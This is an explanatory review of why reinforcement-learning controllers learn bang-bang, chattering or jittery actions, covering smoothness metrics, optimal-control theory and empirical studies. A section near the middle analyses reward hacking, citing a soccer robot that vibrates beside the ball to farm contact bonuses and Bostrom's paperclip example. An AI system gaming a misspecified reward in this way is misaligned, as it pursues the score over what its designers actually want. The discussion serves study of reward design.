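# Oscillation, chattering and bang-bang control learned by continuous-control reinforcement learning agents

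## Continuous control, action limits and how jitter is measured

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a program to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, drones and simulated bodies. The task is called continuous control when the controller outputs real-valued commands within fixed limits, such as motor torques or thrusts. The controller can choose any value within those limits, but many trained controllers jump between the two extremes or oscillate at high frequency where a steady command would have done as well. Some of this behaviour follows from the reward, because for many common rewards the best possible controller uses extreme commands. The learning process adds further switching that is not needed to maximise the reward.

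The trembling can appear in a very simple task. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) introduces a tracking problem in which a controller moves a point along a line from position c to a goal g. At each step the controller receives the gap, s = g − c, and outputs a number a, which moves the point by that amount. There is no inertia or noise, so a = s tracks the goal perfectly, and a plot of action against gap should show a straight line. The algorithms tested instead learned something close to a binary step, with a large move one way when the gap is positive and a large move the other way when it is negative. The command then oscillates while the point hovers around its goal.

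### The control loop

An agent receives an observation of its environment, which for a robot usually means joint angles, speeds and orientation. The policy, or actor, is the learned function, usually a neural network, that turns this observation into an action. The environment changes in response and returns a reward and a new observation, and the loop repeats. Control engineers call the agent a controller and the environment a plant, and they use costs instead of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

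An action usually has several components, one per actuator, each with a lower and an upper limit. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated walker with 80 muscles, each of which takes a command between 0 and 1. Their simulator advances in one-millisecond steps and holds each command for four steps, so the policy acts 250 times a second. A command can reverse at most once per control step, so the fastest oscillation a 250 Hz policy can produce is 125 Hz. Mysore and colleagues found that networks allowed to act much faster than the machine can respond seemed more prone to learn non-smooth control.

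Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the agent in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. He et al. used γ = 0.99, which gives 100 steps, or 0.4 seconds of walking at 250 Hz.

Many algorithms also train a critic, or Q-function, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), its successor TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC) adjust the policy to raise the critic's estimate for the actions it chooses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the other common algorithm in this literature, makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the policy's average for that state.

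### What the reward measures

Four forms of reward cover most tasks. For the point on the line they are:

- negative distance to the goal, r = −|g − c|
- negative squared tracking error, r = −(g − c)²
- minus one for every step until the point arrives
- sparse success, which is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else

None of these forms includes the action a, so a tremor lowers the reward only through the displacement it causes. If it shakes the point by 0.01 around the goal, the penalty is 0.01 under negative distance and 0.0001 under squared error. A sparse reward gives no penalty, provided it counts anything within 0.01 of the goal as success. The third form depends only on the time of arrival. A discounted sparse reward also favors earlier arrival, but more weakly. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

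Larger tasks build on these forms. He and colleagues rewarded their walker for matching a recorded human gait, using exponentials of squared errors with a maximum total of 17 per step. Their formula does not include the muscle commands. Some benchmarks do penalize effort. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) classified eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies, and listed an energy-type penalty on the action in two of them.

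### From network output to bounded command

A learning agent has to try actions that it does not yet know to be good, so during training most policies are random. The network gives a mean μ for each action component, and the algorithm draws the action from a Gaussian distribution around it with standard deviation σ:

u = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise

A Gaussian is unbounded, so a value sampled from it can exceed an actuator's limits. Clipping, which DDPG and TD3 use, replaces any value beyond a limit with that limit. Squashing applies the hyperbolic tangent, a = tanh(u), which maps any real number to a value between −1 and 1. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) describes squashing, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still presents it as the common choice.

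Both maps are flat or nearly flat at the ends, which affects learning. With μ = 0, noise of ±0.5 moves a squashed action between −0.46 and 0.46. With μ = 3, the same noise moves it only between 0.987 and 0.998. *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) pointed out that when the mean before squashing is large, the action stays almost at the limit regardless of the noise, and exploration along that component nearly stops.

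After training, the agent no longer needs to explore, so practitioners normally drop the noise and use the mean action. The PPO controller in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), for example, samples actions in training and uses the mean at test time. Removing the noise can also improve performance. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) uses a different kind of policy, which transforms random starting noise into an action over several steps. Starting from zero instead raised its motion-tracking reward from 38.4 to 45.5, with a wide spread around both figures. The choice matters even more for studying jitter, because drawing fresh noise at every step itself makes the actions jitter. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes smoothness from the mean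 action alone.

Removing the noise does not necessarily move commands away from their limits. In the clipped muscle policy of He and colleagues, 89.07% of commands lay within 5% of a limit, compared with the 10% expected if commands were spread evenly over the range. When the researchers set σ to zero on the same visited states, the figure was still 83.83%, because the means themselves had moved outwards. About 82% of the means lay beyond the limits, where clipping turns them into exactly 0 or 1.

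### Saturation, bang-bang switching and tremor

Words like "jitter" cover several different faults. Saturation means that an action component lies at or very near a limit. Bang-bang control uses only the limits and switches between them. Small high-frequency oscillation can occur anywhere in the action range.

Saturation, high-frequency oscillation and bang-bang control do not always occur together. An arm that holds a heavy load at full torque is saturated but never switches. A command that alternates between 0.28 and 0.32 at every step oscillates at high frequency without reaching the action limits. A bang-bang policy can also switch slowly, pushing fully left for one second and fully right for the next, which produces occasional large jumps but almost no high-frequency oscillation.

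The behaviour can also change within one episode. In the cart-pole task, a cart moves back and forth to swing a hinged pole upright and then balance it. Seyde and colleagues found that a trained Gaussian policy used extreme commands for the swing-up and near-zero commands for the balancing. A single saturation figure for the whole episode would not show this difference.

They displayed their results as histograms, sorting the actions of 1,000 steps into 11 bins. Histograms show saturation well but switching poorly, because they discard the order of the actions. Five hundred steps at −1 followed by 500 at +1 produce the same histogram as 1,000 steps that alternate between −1 and +1, even though the first sequence switches once and the second switches 999 times.

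The term "chattering" can also confuse readers, because in optimal control, the mathematical theory of finding the best possible controller, it means switching infinitely many times in a finite time. Seyde and colleagues point out that a controller that acts in discrete steps cannot do this. For learned policies, the word can therefore only mean very rapid switching.

These faults can occur independently, so one number cannot capture them. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) reports return, smoothness and the squared size of the action separately, which is better than the more common practice of reporting only return and smoothness.

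### The smoothness score

Return alone is a poor measure of jitter. On Pendulum, a task in which a motor swings up a single rod, Ahn and colleagues trained SAC with and without a term that discourages changes in action. The returns were nearly the same (−149.0 and −149.3), but the standard measure of jitter differed by a factor of more than three.

That measure goes back to Mysore and colleagues. It starts from a Fourier transform, which rewrites the recorded command as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. Earlier work had looked for tall peaks at high frequency. The commands of neural networks often had no distinct peak, only sizeable amplitudes spread across the spectrum, so Mysore and colleagues added up the whole of it:

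Sm = (2 / (n · f_s)) · Σ M_i · f_i, with the sum running from i = 1 to n

Here f_s is the sampling frequency, normally the number of actions per second, and n is the number of frequency components. The i-th component has frequency f_i and amplitude M_i. The samples can resolve frequencies up to f_s/2, the Nyquist frequency, and the factor 2/f_s rescales the frequencies so that this maximum becomes 1. Lower scores mean smoother commands.

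A two-second recording of a policy that acts 50 times a second has 50 frequency components between 0.5 and 25 Hz. An oscillation of amplitude 0.1 at 20 Hz scores 2/(50 × 50) × 0.1 × 20 = 0.0016. The same amplitude at 2 Hz scores 0.00016, a tenth as much. Faster oscillations should score higher because fast reversals are generally harder on a motor.

The score can miss saturation. A command that stays at its upper limit for the whole recording has no component above zero frequency, so it scores zero, the best possible value.

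A score that sums amplitude times frequency across the spectrum barely distinguishes slow from fast switching between the action limits. A square wave is a sum of sine waves at 1, 3, 5 and further odd multiples of its own frequency, with amplitudes that shrink roughly as 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, so amplitude times frequency is about the same for each sine wave. In a slower square wave, each sine wave adds less to the score, but proportionally more of them fit below the Nyquist frequency, and the two effects nearly cancel. At 50 Hz, over recordings of equal length, a command that jumps between its limits once a second scores within one per cent of a command that jumps five times a second. Measuring how often a bang-bang policy switches therefore requires counting the switches.

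*Athena-WBC* (2026), on whole-body control of humanoid robots, instead measures the share of the action's energy at high frequencies. A controller trained without smoothness terms had a higher share than the comparison controller on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips. Halving the whole command would halve Sm but leave this share unchanged, so the share doesn't measure how hard the signal shakes the machine.

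Comparing scores between tasks is unreliable, as Mysore and colleagues warned when they introduced the measure. In *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) agree that a good value differs from task to task, but describe the score as independent of the control rate. That is true only if frequencies are measured relative to the control rate. A 20 Hz tremor is close to the maximum frequency for a 50 Hz policy but far below the maximum for a 250 Hz policy, so with n held equal, the 250 Hz policy would get a fifth of the score for the same physical shaking.

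Comparisons between papers fare worse, even for the same algorithm on the same task. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, print the same formula as Mysore and colleagues and Christmann and colleagues, and Ahn and colleagues state that they use the 2020 score. The table lists the four papers' scores for policies without any smoothing:

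| Policy and task | Mysore and colleagues | Christmann and colleagues | Kwak and Hwang | Ahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Pendulum | 0.0093 | 0.77 | – | 0.469 |
| SAC, Pendulum | 0.0093 | – | – | 0.984 |
| SAC, LunarLander | 0.0081 | – | 0.296 | 0.424 |

The 2020 values are roughly 35 to 105 times smaller. Scaling is a likely reason, because many Fourier routines return magnitudes that grow with the number of samples, and using these directly as M_i gives much larger values than converting them to amplitudes first. Training settings and task versions differ too. The ranking of algorithms also changes between columns, with PPO and SAC tied on Pendulum in the first and SAC scoring twice as high as PPO in the last.

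Sensor noise also changes the score. For SAC on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Ahn and colleagues measured 1.507 with clean observations. When they added noise of up to a tenth of each reading's usual standard deviation, the same policies scored 2.199. The score is defensible only for comparing methods within one study, on one task and under one noise condition, with the return reported beside it. *DAMPER* (2026) compares methods this way on six tasks, with five training runs per method and ten test episodes per run.

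## Why rewards that ignore effort favour extreme and switching actions

Jitter measures describe a command but do not explain why it jitters. One possible explanation is that a jittering command maximises the reward. For a large class of machines, optimal control theory can be used to determine which rewards favour jitter, and this depends mostly on how the reward penalises the action.

### The maximum principle

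Take a machine whose state s (its positions and speeds, say) changes at the rate

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)·a, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1

The term f(s) covers what happens without any action, such as the effects of gravity and momentum, and g(s) gives the effect of the action. The action enters linearly, so doubling the command doubles its effect. Robots with ordinary joints fit this form because acceleration is proportional to force, and *HJB Optimal Feedback Control with Deep Differential Value Functions and Action Constraints* (Lutter, Belousov et al., 2019) uses it for mechanical systems in general. Many robot policies output a target angle instead of a torque, and a low-level controller converts the gap between the target and actual angles into torque. This torque is still linear in the target as long as the motor stays within its limits, so the argument also covers these policies.

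The agent has to maximise a state reward r(s) minus an action cost c(a), added up over time:

∫ [r(s) − c(a)] dt

The derivation, which Seyde and colleagues apply to reinforcement learning, starts from a function called the Hamiltonian:

H = r(s) − c(a) + pᵀ(f(s) + g(s)·a)

The costate p is a vector with one entry for each component of the state. Each entry is the rate at which the remaining return rises as that component increases. H therefore adds up the current reward, the penalty on the action and the value of the change in state that the action causes. The costate changes over time as dp/dt = −∂H/∂s.

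Pontryagin's maximum principle says that along an optimal trajectory, the action maximises H at almost every instant, with s and p at their values on that trajectory. It is a necessary condition, so a trajectory can satisfy it without being optimal. Its use is that it replaces a search over whole trajectories with a search over one number at a time. Only two terms of H contain a. With w = pᵀg(s), the problem at each instant is to

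maximise w·a − c(a) over −1 ≤ a ≤ 1

The switching function w measures how much one more unit of action adds to the return. If the reward ignores effort, w·a is linear in a, so it is highest at one end of the action's range. The best action is therefore +1 when w is positive and −1 when w is negative, regardless of the size of w. Even a joint whose torque barely affects the return should get full torque in whichever direction helps, because each unit of torque adds the same amount.

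With several actuators, each component has its own switching function, and the best command puts every component at one of its limits. This holds for the common reward forms, from negative distance to sparse success, because none of them contains an action cost. A perfect critic would match the exact Q-function, which over a short control step Δt is, to first order, an action-independent term plus Δt·w·a. A policy that climbs this critic moves towards a limit in almost every state.

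### Three action costs

An absolute-value penalty, c = |a|, suits a thruster that burns propellant in proportion to its thrust. The penalty is 1 per unit of action. If a unit of action is worth less than that, the best action is zero, and if it is worth more, the best action is again the limit. Engineers call this pattern bang-off-bang control.

A squared penalty, c = a², suits an electric motor, which loses energy as heat roughly in proportion to the square of its torque. The marginal penalty is now 2a, so it grows with the action. The agent should increase the action until the marginal penalty equals w, at a = w/2, or until it reaches the limit if w is above 2.

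| Action cost | Best action | w = 0.4 | w = 1.5 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | sign of w | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute value | zero while w is between −1 and 1, otherwise sign of w | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | w/2, cut off at ±1 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1 |

Lutter and colleagues show that any strictly convex action cost, not only the square, gives a single best action that varies smoothly with w until it reaches a limit. A strictly convex cost is one whose marginal cost keeps rising. They also derive the cost that makes a desired policy shape optimal. One such cost makes a = tanh(w/β) the best action, where β is the weight on the cost. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the sign function. At w = 0.5, the action is 0.46 when β = 1 and 0.9999 when β = 0.1. A small weight on the action cost can therefore leave the policy effectively bang-bang.

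### Moving a mass by one metre

A mass of 1 kg has to move one metre, from rest to rest, with a force u between −1 and 1 newton. The reward is −1 per second until it arrives. With v for the speed, the Hamiltonian is

H = −1 + p₁v + p₂u

The position does not appear in H, so p₁ is constant. The switching function, p₂, changes at the constant rate −p₁, so it crosses zero at most once and the best force switches at most once. The mass accelerates at full force for one second, covering half a metre and reaching 1 m/s, and then brakes at full force for another second. The move takes 2 s, and its effort, the integral of the squared force, is 2.

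If the force instead falls linearly from +1 to −1 over a move of T seconds, the mass travels T²/6 metres. One metre therefore takes √6 ≈ 2.45 s, and the effort is T/3 ≈ 0.82, the minimum for a one-metre move of that duration. This move takes 22% longer than the bang-bang one and uses 59% less effort. The reward of −1 per second does not include effort, so the bang-bang move scores higher, at −2 compared with −2.45.

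This ramp is also the exact optimum for another reward, which charges one point per second plus the squared force. Charging the absolute force instead produces a move with a coasting phase in the middle:

| Reward per second | Best force | Duration | Integral of absolute force | Integral of squared force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | full forward 1 s, full reverse 1 s | 2.00 s | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 minus the absolute force | full forward 0.58 s, none 1.15 s, full reverse 0.58 s | 2.31 s | 1.15 | 1.15 |
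| −1 minus the squared force | straight ramp from +1 to −1 | 2.45 s | 1.22 | 0.82 |

In all three cases the switching function is a straight line that crosses zero at the halfway point, and the force differs only because the objective differs. Penalizing effort does not remove every abrupt change. Even the ramp jumps from zero to full force at the start and jumps again at the end, because the squared-force penalty depends on the size of the force, not on how fast it changes.

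### Fuller's problem

A small change to the reward makes infinitely many switches optimal for the same mass, instead of one. *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation control* (2013) cites the source of this example, a paper on relay control that A. T. Fuller presented in Moscow in 1960. Instead of favouring speed, the reward penalises the squared distance from the target, as −½x², and force up to the limit of 1 again carries no penalty.

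The best force depends on which side of a curve the mass is on, in a plane with position x on one axis and speed v on the other. *Geometric Optimal Control and Applications to Aerospace* (2017) gives the curve as

x = −ξ·v·|v|, with ξ = √((√33 − 1)/24) ≈ 0.445

The best force is +1 to the left of the curve and −1 to the right. A mass with speed v needs 0.5v² metres to stop at full braking force. Under this rule it starts braking only 0.445v² metres before the target, which is slightly too late, so it overshoots. Braking late still reduces the total squared error, because the mass spends less time far from the target, where the error is largest. It then comes to rest a short distance past the target, and the same problem repeats at a smaller scale, so it brakes late again.

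Starting at rest one metre away, the mass switches to braking after 1.03 s and stops after 2.06 s, 5.9 cm past the target. It then overshoots by 3.4 mm on the other side, and after that by 0.2 mm. Each overshoot is about a seventeenth of the previous one and takes about a quarter of the time. The mass switches infinitely many times, but the intervals shrink fast enough that it comes to rest exactly on the target after 2.72 s.

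Lokutsievskiy and Zelikin (2025) state the general theorem in *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering*. From every starting point there is exactly one optimal trajectory. It reaches the target in finite time with the force always at a limit, and each interval between switches is μ ≈ 0.242 times the one before, where μ solves μ⁴ − 3μ³ − 4μ² − 3μ + 1 = 0. The proof uses a symmetry of the problem. Scaling time and speed by λ and distance by λ² keeps the force within the same limits and scales the total cost by λ⁵, so a scaled copy of an optimal trajectory is also optimal.

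The extra switching reduces the error only slightly. From one metre away, the single-switch move has an integrated squared error of 0.7667, and Fuller's solution has 0.7640, about a third of one per cent lower. The gentle ramp from the previous example has an error of 0.91, 19% higher than Fuller's solution. A squared-error reward therefore strongly favours using full force, but only very weakly favours continuing to switch near the target.

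#### Singular arcs

The infinite switching is related to how the switching function w behaves at zero. If w is zero only for an instant, the action jumps from one limit to the other. If w stays at zero for a while, H does not depend on the action, so the maximum principle does not determine the action. Control theorists call such a stretch a singular arc, and they usually find the action there by differentiating w until the action appears.

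For Fuller's mass, H = −½x² + p₁v + p₂u, and the switching function w is again p₂. Its second derivative is −x, its third is −v and its fourth is −u. For w to stay at zero, these must also be zero, so on the singular arc the mass sits still on the target with no force applied. *Geometric Optimal Control and Applications to Aerospace* states the general rule that when the action first appears in the fourth derivative or later, a full-force stretch cannot connect directly to the singular arc, and the command has to chatter as it approaches the arc.

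A point without inertia, whose speed is the command itself, behaves differently. The action already appears in the second derivative, and the optimal behaviour is to travel to the goal at full speed and stop. This is close to the tracking task of Mysore and colleagues, in which trained policies oscillated around the goal even though the reward did not require it.

Seyde and colleagues write that a controllable linear system, one whose actions can steer it to any state, has no singular arcs. This is true for minimum-time rewards but not for all others. Fuller's mass, for example, is linear and controllable but has a singular arc.

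Chattering optima also occur outside Fuller's problem. *Packings of Smoothed Polygons* (2024) recounts that mathematicians first thought the problem was an oddity, until Kupka proved that chattering trajectories occur whenever the state space has enough dimensions. Kupka's result concerns trajectories that satisfy the maximum principle, which need not be optimal, and it does not identify which robot tasks have them. Adding a squared penalty on force, however small its weight, removes chattering from Fuller's problem because the best force then varies continuously with w instead of jumping.

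### What a fixed time step changes

In the one-metre version of Fuller's problem, the gap between the fourth and fifth switch is 18 milliseconds. A policy that acts 50 times a second must hold each command for at least 20 milliseconds, so it can make only about four switches. At 250 Hz it can make about six. *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (2024) similarly notes that when a controller runs a chattering trajectory at a finite rate, the total change in its command is finite, and real equipment can follow the trajectory. Fuller's optimum is a short burst of switching followed by rest, so it cannot explain why a robot trembles continuously while standing.

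A fixed control step also makes some intermediate actions optimal. When the ideal moment to switch falls partway through a step, the agent needs an intermediate force for that step to get the same effect. It needs intermediate forces more often close to the goal, where full force for a whole step would overshoot. Seyde and colleagues note that the maximum principle does not carry over to discrete time without further assumptions, but they found their control steps short enough for the continuous-time theory to be a good approximation.

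Rewards that count whole steps also give some different action sequences the same return. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) used a mass like the one above, with steps of 0.05 s, a reward of −1 per step and an episode that ended once position and speed were both within 0.1 of zero. Shamass states that intermediate actions are never optimal in this task. This is true in continuous time, but here a slightly weaker push that reaches the target within the same step earns the same return. An agent can therefore get close to the best possible return without using the limits at every step. Ordinary SAC came close, with a return of −31.6 against −30.3 for a hand-tuned bang-bang controller.

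A more awkward effect appears when the reward checks the position only at the end of each step. Suppose the mass passes through its target at 0.01 m/s and each step lasts 20 milliseconds. One step of full reverse force brings it back to the target at the end of the step, now moving at 0.01 m/s the other way. One step of full forward force then reverses the motion again. The command can alternate between its limits forever while every measured error is zero, although the mass moves 0.05 mm away between measurements. Control engineers call this intersample ripple. If the mass starts at rest 0.1 mm from the target, this sequence even gives the lowest possible squared error, because it brings the measured error to zero one step sooner than any sequence that ends at rest. The advantage is far too small to matter in training, but it shows that squared error alone does not penalise this kind of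 tremor. The effect also depends on the simulator. A simulator that updates the speed first and uses the new speed for the whole step, as in Shamass's task, would register the displacement.

### Rewards that pay for the oscillation itself

In all of these examples the agent switches to get somewhere quickly or accurately, but some rewards reinforce the switching itself. The standard example is a soccer robot that earns a bonus for touching the ball. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, and they trace the story to Ng and colleagues. In Murphy's version, the agent switches between touching and not touching the ball instead of trying to win.

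Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each new contact, can make one every second step, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Endless tapping is then worth 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …, or about 50 points. If a goal is worth 40 points and ends the episode, the best policy is to keep tapping and never score.

The oscillation can also be slow. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short chain of states. Every move costs 1 point, and a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back then yield 2 − 1 = 1 point, so without discounting the agent can collect unlimited points by going back and forth, which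 is more than the 100 points it would get at the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that a bonus must have to avoid this. The designer picks a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is, and adds to each step's reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. In Klassen's chain, the potential rises by 3 per state towards the goal. A forward move now earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward move earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip costs 2 points, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus. For the soccer robot, let Φ be 1 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise. Making contact earns 0.99 and releasing the ball costs 1. The release comes one step later, so its discounted cost is 0.99, and the two cancel.

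The general proof uses the same cancellation. In the discounted sum of the bonuses, each Φ(s′) cancels the Φ(s) of the next step, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The optimal Q-function therefore changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of bonus can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

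The guarantee can fail if an episode ends after N steps, because a term γᴺΦ(s_N) is left over and the agent can influence it through the state in which it finishes. Forbes and colleagues describe the standard fix, which is to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) adds that this should happen only at a true ending such as a fall, and that the γ in the bonus has to match the agent's discount factor. That project trained humanoid robots to kick and used a potential based on how close the robot was to losing its balance. The designers could give this term a large weight, but not their other rewards, because those trade stability against kick quality.

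#### Why shaping leaves a bang-bang optimum in place

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is optimal, so if bang-bang control is optimal under the original reward, it is also optimal under the shaped reward. In the one-metre move, if the potential is minus the distance to the target and there is no discounting, shaping adds one point in total to both the bang-bang move and the ramp. The bang-bang score rises from −2 to −1 and the ramp score from −2.45 to −1.45, so the gap remains 0.45. Shamass's task included shaping of this kind, and its optimum was still full thrust with a single switch.

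Adding an effort term to the potential also does not solve this problem. The potential depends on the state, and two policies that pass through similar states can use very different forces. A designer could add the previous action to the state and give a higher potential to states in which that action was small, but the bonuses would still cancel over the episode. A large action would lower the total at one step and raise it by the same amount later. To discourage extreme or rapidly changing actions, a reward has to change which policy is optimal, and potential-based shaping is designed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

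### Whether this counts as reward hacking

Murphy describes reward hacking as what happens when an agent maximises a misspecified reward and the result is not what the user wanted. His example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an agent that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because its user forgot to rule out killing people. Bang-bang control on a robot fits this description fairly well. The designer wanted a fast walk that would not wear out the gearboxes but rewarded only speed, so the agent learned to walk fast without regard for gearbox wear.

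The tapping soccer robot, however, is a clearer case of a reward that doesn't match the intended task, because the robot collects points without playing soccer. The mass that moves one metre in 2 s has done what the designer asked for, and no controller with the same motor could do it faster. The only complaint is that it uses too much effort, which the reward left out, and whether that complaint is justified depends on how much effort matters to the designer. Suppose the designer would accept a delay of k seconds to save one unit of effort. With effort converted to seconds at that rate, the bang-bang move totals 2 + 2k and the ramp totals 2.45 + 0.82k, so the ramp is better only if k is above about 0.38.

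In a simulator, k may well be zero. Simulated motors do not heat up or wear unless someone programs them to, so a benchmark that scores only running speed leaves out nothing that exists in its world. Extreme actions are then the correct solution. The reward becomes misspecified when someone runs the same policy on a machine whose motors do heat up and wear. Seyde and colleagues similarly warn that maximising return alone can exploit peculiarities of the simulation, so return is not enough to compare algorithms meant for real robots.

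The lack of an effort penalty explains only behaviour that raises the return. If a policy oscillates around its goal but would get at least as high a return by holding still, the oscillation must come from the way the agent learned. Adding an effort penalty may still suppress it.

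## Evidence that trained policies go to the action limits

Optimal control theory describes the best possible controller, which a trained network only approximates, so measurements are needed to show whether trained policies use extreme actions. Practitioners had often noticed that they do, and in 2021 Seyde and colleagues tested this across several algorithms and tasks. Their results support the claim that extreme actions alone are enough to earn a high return. The results are often cited as evidence that policies prefer extreme actions when free to choose any action, but they support that claim less strongly.

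### Policies restricted to the two extremes

Seyde and colleagues replaced the policy's Gaussian output with a Bernoulli distribution. For each action component, the network outputs a probability p, and the agent applies the upper limit with probability p and the lower limit otherwise. A robot with six joints then has 2⁶ = 64 possible commands.

They made this change in four algorithms: PPO, SAC, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) and DreamerV2. Like SAC, MPO reuses old experience, but it updates the policy without differentiating through sampled actions, so it could handle two-valued output without modification. DreamerV2 works from camera images and trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment. The eight DeepMind Control Suite tasks ranged from the cart-pole, with one action component, to a walking dog with 38.

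On most tasks the two-valued policies earned about as much as the Gaussian ones, and sometimes more. The exceptions had different causes:

- On Cartpole Swingup, where the reward charges for effort, the two-valued policy swung the pole up and balanced it, but kept paying for full force because it could not choose a smaller one.
- SAC did worse with two values on the cart-pole tasks. It regulates its own randomness towards a target, the scale of that target differs between a coin flip and a Gaussian, and some policies settled too early.
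- DreamerV2 did poorly on Finger Spin, in which a robot finger spins a hinged object. Its Gaussian version had trouble there too, and the researchers suggest that extreme commands make it harder to learn a model from images.

Only the Cartpole Swingup result shows a need for intermediate actions, and that need came from the reward. Adding zero as a third action avoided most of the penalty incurred while balancing, but the policy learned more slowly on the cart-pole tasks.

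### What unrestricted policies chose

The histograms come from MPO policies with ordinary Gaussian outputs, so the policies could have chosen any action value. On the Finger, Walker and Quadruped tasks, most actions fell into the outermost bins. The cart-pole policy switches from extreme to near-zero commands once the pole is upright, which is consistent with the penalty on effort in its reward.

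Humanoid Walk is harder to explain. Its reward also includes an effort penalty, yet some joints still showed bang-bang behavior, and which joints did so varied between training runs. The reward and algorithm were the same in every run, so they cannot explain this variation. Seyde and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that a fixed action penalty doesn't always prevent a policy from relying on large switches.

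The histograms cover only MPO, so there is less evidence for the claim about unrestricted policies than for the comparison of returns, which covers all four algorithms.

### The imitation test

A two-valued policy might earn a high return because of how it explores during training. Full-force actions carry the agent further, so it may find rewards sooner, which could make up for cruder control.

To separate the two effects, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies by imitation. A student policy acted in the environment, and a fully trained Gaussian teacher supplied the correct action for each state the student reached, so the student did not have to discover good actions itself. Some students had Gaussian output and copied the teacher's actions directly. Others had two-valued output and learned from the teacher's actions rounded to the nearer extreme, so that 0.9 and 0.2 both became 1.

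If the teacher had depended on the difference between 0.2 and 0.9, converting its actions to two values should have lowered the students' performance. The two groups of students performed similarly on every task except Humanoid, where the two-valued students did worse. This matches the mixed histograms for Humanoid.

Seyde and colleagues conclude that the teachers consistently used bang-bang control and that their departures from it had little effect on performance. The test supports the second claim better than the first, because a student limited to two values can imitate a teacher that uses intermediate commands by switching between the two. If a full push overshoots, the teacher's next label points the other way. A student that pushes fully right 65% of the time and fully left 35% of the time applies an average command of 0.3. The test shows that most of the tasks can be solved without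 intermediate commands, but the histograms are better evidence that the teachers had stopped using them.

### Changed bodies, delays and sensor faults

Seyde and colleagues used MPO on the cart-pole, walker and quadruped to test whether bang-bang control is as fragile as a control engineer would expect, since a full-force response to a late or false reading can overshoot badly. They first trained policies on bodies with different masses, shapes and friction or damping. Two-valued and Gaussian policies learned about equally well on all of them.

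They then took policies trained under ideal conditions and ran them, without further training, under five kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Setting |
|---|---|
| Slower control | a tenth of the normal rate on the cart-pole, a fifth on the walker, a quarter on the quadruped |
| Stuck sensors | a reading freezes for 5 steps, with probability 0.05 |
| Dropped sensors | a reading becomes zero for 5 steps, with probability 0.05 |
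| Delay | observations arrive 6 steps late |
| Noise | random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 |

The two kinds of policy again performed similarly relative to their undisturbed scores. The researchers suggest that the robot's dynamics act as a low-pass filter, meaning the body responds to slow changes in force but barely to fast ones.

If a force of 1 newton on a 1 kg mass reverses every second, the mass swings back and forth over 25 cm. If it reverses every 20 milliseconds, the mass moves over only 0.1 mm. Switching 50 times faster reduces the movement by a factor of 2,500 because the force changes the position only by first changing the velocity.

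Filtering is a plausible explanation, but the robustness tests are weak evidence that bang-bang control is as robust as smooth control. On the walker and quadruped, the Gaussian policies were largely bang-bang too, so the tests compared similar behaviours. The study also used action penalties to train smooth policies, which allow a fairer comparison, and found their gaits only slightly more robust.

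### Q-learning with two or three actions per joint

Later work dropped the policy network. In Q-learning, the agent trains only a critic, which estimates the value of each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. This is simple when there are few actions, but a body with 38 action components and three options for each has 3³⁸ possible actions, more than 10¹⁸.

Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, avoided this by splitting the critic into one term per component:

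Q(s, a) = (1/M) · Σ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ), with the sum running over the M components

In a decoupled Q-network, each term of the value estimate depends on the robot's full state but on only one component of the action. The best action therefore combines the best option for each component. With 38 components and three options for each, the agent compares 38 × 3 = 114 numbers.

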